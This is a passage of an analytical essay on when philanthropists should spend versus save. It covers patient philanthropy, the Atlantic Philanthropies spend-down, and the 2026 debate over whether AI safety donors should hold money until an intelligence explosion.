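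The best giving opportunities may also disappear. Bouchard estimates that $10 billion would save at least 1,818,000 lives now, at $5,500 each. If the poorest countries reach the present American income in a century, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only 1,157,000. On these figures, the cost rises by about 7.5 percent a year, only slightly faster than the 7 percent return, so a small change in either rate would reverse the result. But a 7 percent return is generous, and at the 5.2 percent real return from the cash example, waiting would save only about 212,000 lives.

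Trammell accepts that waiting exactly a hundred years could be a mistake. He claims that until patient donors control a large share of the funding, giving at some later date is probably better than giving today. Poor countries may also fail to catch up with rich ones, and new opportunities appear. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* notes that GiveWell listed three charities it thought were at least five times as good as cash transfers in 2015 and seven in 2018, though three years of one evaluator's lists are weak evidence about the next fifty years.

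The pseudonymous writer gwern argued online that long-lived foundations often fail. In his 2020 paper, Trammell responded by suggesting that many of the failed institutions were never meant to be permanent. gwern replied in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* that temples, monasteries and waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments) plainly were, and that Islamic law did not even allow a temporary waqf. gwern seems right about this.

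Trammell's second answer was statistical. If a conquest that wipes out every waqf in a region has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year, each waqf has about a 0.7 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. But one conquest ends them all, so a billion failures may be evidence of only one conquest. This is correct, and the yearly risk could therefore be modest even though almost no waqfs survive, but that does not make a thousand-year plan likely to work.

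Gwern also mentions Wellington R. Burt's estate, which avoided scandal and expropriation. Its trustees still turned the equivalent of about $400 million into about $100 million over almost a century, while the American economy boomed. A fund can apparently lose most of its money just through poor management.

The law is another obstacle. Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. In the United States, the 5 percent minimum would stop a private foundation from spending only 0.5 percent. The minimum does not apply to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which donors recommend grants. These funds held almost $150 billion around 2020, and a bill introduced in the Senate in 2021 would have imposed payout requirements on them too. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* describes the Patient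 Philanthropy Fund as a special trust within Founders Pledge's British charity, a structure that avoids the American rule.

Bouchard's more serious objection is that voters would ban these foundations if they ever became as rich as the arithmetic implies, a chance he puts at about 100 percent. Trammell replied that his argument allows for a significant yearly risk of expropriation. But a constant risk only slows the fund's growth, while a risk that rises with the fund's size may limit how large it can get. Gwern finds a rising risk very plausible, and Trammell argues against it in his paper. If Gwern is right, the thousand-year plan fails, though a 50-year plan for a small fund could still make sense.

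Humanity might go extinct before a patient donor gives the money away. Trammell argues that investors should demand an extra percentage point of return for each extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk, and that this higher return roughly compensates the donor for waiting. He grants that this does not hold if spending now could permanently lower the risk.

The growth of knowledge also mostly favours waiting. A donor two hundred years ago could not have chosen anti-malarial bed nets, because nobody had invented them or understood germs. Trammell adds that development economics is only a few decades old and has already changed its methods several times. A fund with some freedom to adapt could also avoid preserving its founder's mistakes, such as the original limits on who could win a Rhodes Scholarship. Bouchard objects that this is free-riding, because someone has to pay for the early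 work that later donors learn from. That is fair, but a small donor can reasonably expect others to pay for that work anyway, while a large foundation can't, especially in a field where it is the main funder.

### What Atlantic gained by holding on

Feeney's gift, worth at most about $1 billion in 1984, paid for more than $8 billion of grants. Atlantic was in a sense a patient investor for decades before it finished spending. The Atlantic Philanthropies attributes the growth to the sale of Duty Free Shoppers and to investments by its finance team and the firm General Atlantic Partners.

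By January 1997 the foundation had given away about $600 million. Counting that money along with the $3.5 billion endowment, its assets had grown roughly 12 to 19 percent a year since 1984, depending on the starting value. After the 2002 decision to close, Atlantic granted about $1.5 billion more than it then held, so its investments kept earning while it spent down. Atlantic Philanthropies (2015) reported net assets of $1.27 billion at the end of 2014, thirty years after the gift.

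If Feeney had been able to sell everything in 1984 and had given the money away at once, he would have given far less than he eventually did. This is awkward for anyone who takes his advice to mean giving as early as possible.

It is only rough evidence for patience, though. The starting value may be too low, since Atlantic Philanthropies calls the valuation conservative. The $8 billion includes years of dividends from a duty-free business as well as the growth of its shares. The total is also not adjusted for inflation, and it leaves out what the early grants achieved while the rest of the money was still invested.

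Most of the early growth also came from a single company. It might have failed, in which case few people would now be discussing Atlantic. A founder with an unusually profitable business has a good reason to keep it for a while, but that reason doesn't apply to a donor with an index fund or to a foundation two hundred years after its founder's death.

The abstracts of Trammell's two papers and the published highlights of his 80,000 Hours interview do not mention Atlantic or limited-life foundations. In his model, however, a foundation that spends down would be the impatient funder. A patient donor with the same interests would have had reason to hold back while Atlantic was making large grants. When Atlantic stopped in 2016, some of its fields had few other donors. Trammell thinks patient donors should save for this kind of fall in funding.

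## When to spend money on AI safety

Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was for years the largest funder of AI safety. Like Feeney, the couple want to give away the vast majority of their wealth during their lifetimes and leave no endowment, according to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). But the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell and Good Ventures ran together, started slowly, with a first yearly budget of 5 percent of the available capital.

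The main reason was inexperience. The staff had more money than time to investigate grants, and they expected giving to peak once they were better at it. They chose 5 percent because it was the legal minimum for private foundations and roughly what the couple's investments might earn after inflation, so the fund would stay about the same size while they learned.

*Should Good Ventures focus on current giving opportunities* (Griffes 2016) argued for giving sooner, partly because strong AI might arrive within 30 years. Later gifts would be useless after a catastrophe and unnecessary in a world of abundance. Griffes, a former GiveWell employee, gave each scenario a probability and a score for how good the world would be, then added up the results for the scenarios that favoured giving now and for those that favoured giving later. Giving now scored 6.12 and giving later scored 0.3, but 5 of the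 points for giving now came from a 5 percent chance of abundance.

A commenter pointed out that Griffes had compared how good the scenarios were, when a donor needs to know how much a gift would change each one. Catastrophe is surely the best reason to hurry, but it scored zero and so added nothing to either side of the comparison. Griffes largely accepted the criticism.

A month later, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky used AI as a reason to hold money back. *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky 2016) kept the 5 percent budget. Karnofsky saw at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years but had found few grants that would reduce the risk, and thought there might be billions of dollars' worth later. As a rough illustration, he imagined four independent ways the last dollar could do five times as much good as GiveWell's top charities, each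 with a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one coming true is then 34 percent, so a saved dollar is worth about 1.7 times a dollar given to those charities today, even if it achieves nothing in the other cases. He called his view tentative and unstable.

Karnofsky waited because the field barely existed, and he was already funding people and organisations to build it. That reason is much weaker now. Open Philanthropy has become Coefficient Giving, and Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, just one of the safety organisations Coefficient Giving funds, runs on a $36 million grant. Good Ventures has also dropped its 2015 method for deciding how much to give GiveWell's top charities. A later note on GiveWell's post says that Good Ventures now agrees a budget with Open Philanthropy based on its total giving and priorities, without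 naming a percentage.

### MacAskill's case for waiting

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded several of effective altruism's main organisations, revived the case for saving in 2026. Trammell's patient donor might wait 50 years or a thousand, but MacAskill wants large donors to wait only until the intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise very fast, and to spend most of their money during that period.

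He set out the idea in a conversation with Tom Davidson, a colleague at the research organisation Forethought. According to the summary of *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the market has not priced in such AI. The money should also buy more later. Charities today can grow only as fast as they can hire and train people, but AI that fully replaces human workers would remove that limit. A donor could then pay for huge amounts of research into defences against engineered diseases, or into how AI systems work internally.

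On this view, money may be most useful when AI comes to match people at nearly all intellectual work, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI), especially for donors who adapt faster than large institutions do. Donors therefore don't have to spend all their money before AGI arrives.

MacAskill would still spend some money now. His critics quote him as saying that present opportunities are worth taking and come to "hundreds of millions per year". He thinks the best use of money today is often to help donors give more, and more effectively, when the explosion comes. He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because the best existing grants can absorb all their money.

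The most prominent reply came from Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give 5 percent of its current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks it should be 30 to 50 percent. MacAskill does not seem to have published the draft, since Forethought's list of his articles, *William MacAskill*, includes nothing on when to give. The 5 percent figure therefore comes from his critics' account of the draft.

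If a donor spread the spending evenly from August 2026, MacAskill's figure would mean spending about 1.5 percent of the original sum each year, and Carol N's would mean spending between 9 and 15 percent. The American payout rule would prevent a private foundation from spending as little as MacAskill suggests.

### A billion dollars now or ten billion later

Carol N's main argument is that other people's giving will grow faster than anyone's investments. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year, half of all giving in the field, or invest it and have $10 billion in a few years. Future donors, many of them with shares in AI companies, are waiting to give $100 billion a year, and their shares will have grown tenfold too. The field would then receive $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion would be 1 percent of the total instead of 50 percent.

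The tenfold return makes no difference here, because everyone holds the same kind of shares. The donor's share falls only because so many new donors arrive.

Carol N assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of total spending. The logarithmic rule that patient philanthropists often use gives an even larger gap. Under that rule, giving $1 billion when others give $1 billion a year does about 70 times as much good as giving $10 billion later, when others give $1 trillion a year. If others give only $100 billion a year by then, the ratio is about 7.

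This reverses one of Trammell's best arguments. His patient donor holds back because impatient donors already fund the present. In Carol N's example, the other donors will spend in the future, so even a donor with no pure time preference should spend now. MacAskill could accept this and still wait, but only if he thought a year of the intelligence explosion would offer about 70 times as much scope for doing good as this year, which he might well think. The disagreement is mostly about that number, which neither side has estimated.

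The expected return is also disputed. A commenter on the Manifund post argued that if such large profits were predictable, everyone who foresaw them should be starting a trading firm. Manifund replied that shares in Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia and similar companies might well keep beating the market, but that total giving would grow far more. The commenter already held as many of these shares as possible and objected only to treating their future returns as known.

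### How much of the new money is real

Carol N's $100 billion a year is much more than anyone has firmly promised. In *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (August 2026), Dina expected the listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies to produce tens of billions of dollars in total. Stan's figure of $40 billion a year depended on two listings.

Anthropic's IPO took place in November. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Before the listing, Pillai valued the company's 5 percent at $48 billion in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, which would make the 5 percent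 worth about $87 billion. That is a one-time sum, and it would not cover even one year of the giving in Carol N's example. The rest would have to come from founders, employees and OpenAI's foundation.

Like the Giving Pledge, a promise to give shares away leaves largely open when the donors will spend the money, and on what. Before the listing, Jeff Kaufman considered when to give as an individual donor in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* and decided he should probably give more that year, since money would go further before the new donors arrived. He listed three ways he could be wrong: Anthropic might fail, the listing might take a long time, or its employees might want to fund different things. The listing has now happened, but the other two doubts remain.

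The first is also a problem for savers. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter shared a 10 percent estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that existing funders such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI, so a crash could shrink current donors' savings and future donors' gifts at the same time.

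Another commenter thought this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less valuable if AI stalled. If so, AI shares suit a safety donor quite well, because they rise in value when the problem is urgent. They are still a bad way to fund salaries that an organisation has already promised.

### What money can't speed up

Carol N's second argument is that good organisations take time to build. They have to work out what to do, find out whether it is useful, and earn people's trust. Donors also need practice, and can learn from past grants only once there are some. A commenter gave examples from disaster preparation, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. A crop trial that needs ten years of harvests can't be finished in one year, however much a donor spends.

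This dispute is partly about labels. MacAskill already favours early spending that prepares donors for the explosion, and Carol N thinks ordinary grants do much the same thing, because today's grantees are the organisations that could absorb large sums later. If that is right, MacAskill's own reasoning supports much more than 5 percent. He also worries that his whole argument would fail if learning to give well at scale depends on slow real-world experience that AI thinking could not speed up. I think this is the weakest point in his case.

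*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) offers some support for early safety work. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during a period of rapid progress. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers later risk, so it helps to do it early. In the model, moving computing power from customers to early safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. But the model leaves out the option of investing money and spending it later, and "early" means early in that period of rapid progress, when MacAskill wants to spend anyway.

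Waiting also raises the question of who will be in charge. Carol N quotes MacAskill as saying that a donor could "offload" running a foundation to "some aligned AI", one that reliably pursues the aims people intend. To Carol N, giving hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems so that they can solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over, and it would be better to spend while people still have power, for example on elections that decide who governs the United States during the explosion. The objection is strongest for alignment research itself, because a donor who waits for trustworthy AI before funding that research needs someone else to solve alignment first.

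Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was harsher, calling MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that a commenter quoted under Carol N's post. He argued that by the time the investments pay off, either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to influence events will have passed. He added that investing in AI may speed up the problem the donor wants to solve. He accepted that donors can hedge across different futures.

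Mowshowitz's argument works well against a donor who waits until the explosion is over. MacAskill wants to spend during it, before the outcome is settled, and whether this would work depends largely on how long it lasts. A foundation could move a great deal of money over several years, but it could probably do very little in a few weeks.

Carol N suggested a deeper reason for the disagreement. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. Someone who believes this has more reason to wait, because it may become clearer during the explosion how to influence what comes after. Someone who mainly fears extinction has to pay for safety work before the dangerous systems exist.

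MacAskill returned to the subject in October 2026 in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, written with his colleague Mia Taylor. They discuss buying AI labour during the explosion, challenges beyond an AI takeover, and why wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving. The published summary does not mention the critics or the 5 percent figure.

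### How soon the deadline might come

Forecasts of the explosion vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for a different milestone, full automation.

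For a donor who thinks money will be useless after AGI, the right rate of spending depends heavily on when they expect AGI to arrive. Under the logarithmic rule, a donor who sees a 50 percent chance of the money becoming useless within 14 years, which is roughly what Erdil's median would imply, should spend about 5 percent a year. If they see the same chance within two years, they should spend about a third each year. MacAskill rejects the view that money will be useless after AGI, so for him an early date mainly brings the best time to spend closer.

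Very short forecasts weaken the arguments on both sides. If the explosion begins in 2027, organisations founded now will have little time to mature, which is a problem for Carol N's case for seeding them. By then, MacAskill's donor will have had only a year of investment growth and almost no practice at giving away large sums.

### Atlantic's deadline and an AI deadline

Neither Carol N's post nor Forethought's summaries mention Atlantic, so any lesson from it for this dispute is an inference from its record.

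Atlantic chose its own deadline, so it could plan its budgets and staffing around it. An AI safety donor can't do this with confidence. A donor who plans for 2027 may have no money left in 2030 with most of the work still to do, while planning for 2040 may mean acting far too late. Spending a set share of the remaining money each year, and adjusting that share as forecasts change, is probably safer than copying Atlantic's schedule.

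Even with an experienced staff, Atlantic also needed about 14 years to commit its last $4 billion and the returns on it. Its grants averaged about $390 million a year. At that pace, Anthropic's pledge alone would last more than 120 years, even at Pillai's lower valuation. Some donors, such as MacKenzie Scott, have moved much faster. But Atlantic's trouble with late planning and rushed final grants is some evidence for Carol N's view that giving well takes practice.

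MacAskill could reply that Atlantic had only human staff. AI could have read its grant applications faster, but it is less clear that AI could have hurried the Irish government or rescued the rushed health care project in California.

He suggests that donors who save could guard against value drift by irrevocably giving their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. Feeney's irrevocable transfer to Atlantic in 1984 is a precedent, but without a precise statement of purpose it did not prevent the later fight with his chief executive.

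The biggest difference between Atlantic's causes and AI safety is that other donors could continue Atlantic's work after it stopped making grants. There were still sick people in Vietnam and suspended students in America for them to help. If advanced AI goes catastrophically wrong, there may be nobody left to help and nobody to take over the work. But if AI progress is slow, a safety donor who has spent everything by 2029 will be unable to respond to later events, just as Atlantic was unable to respond when federal policy on school discipline changed.
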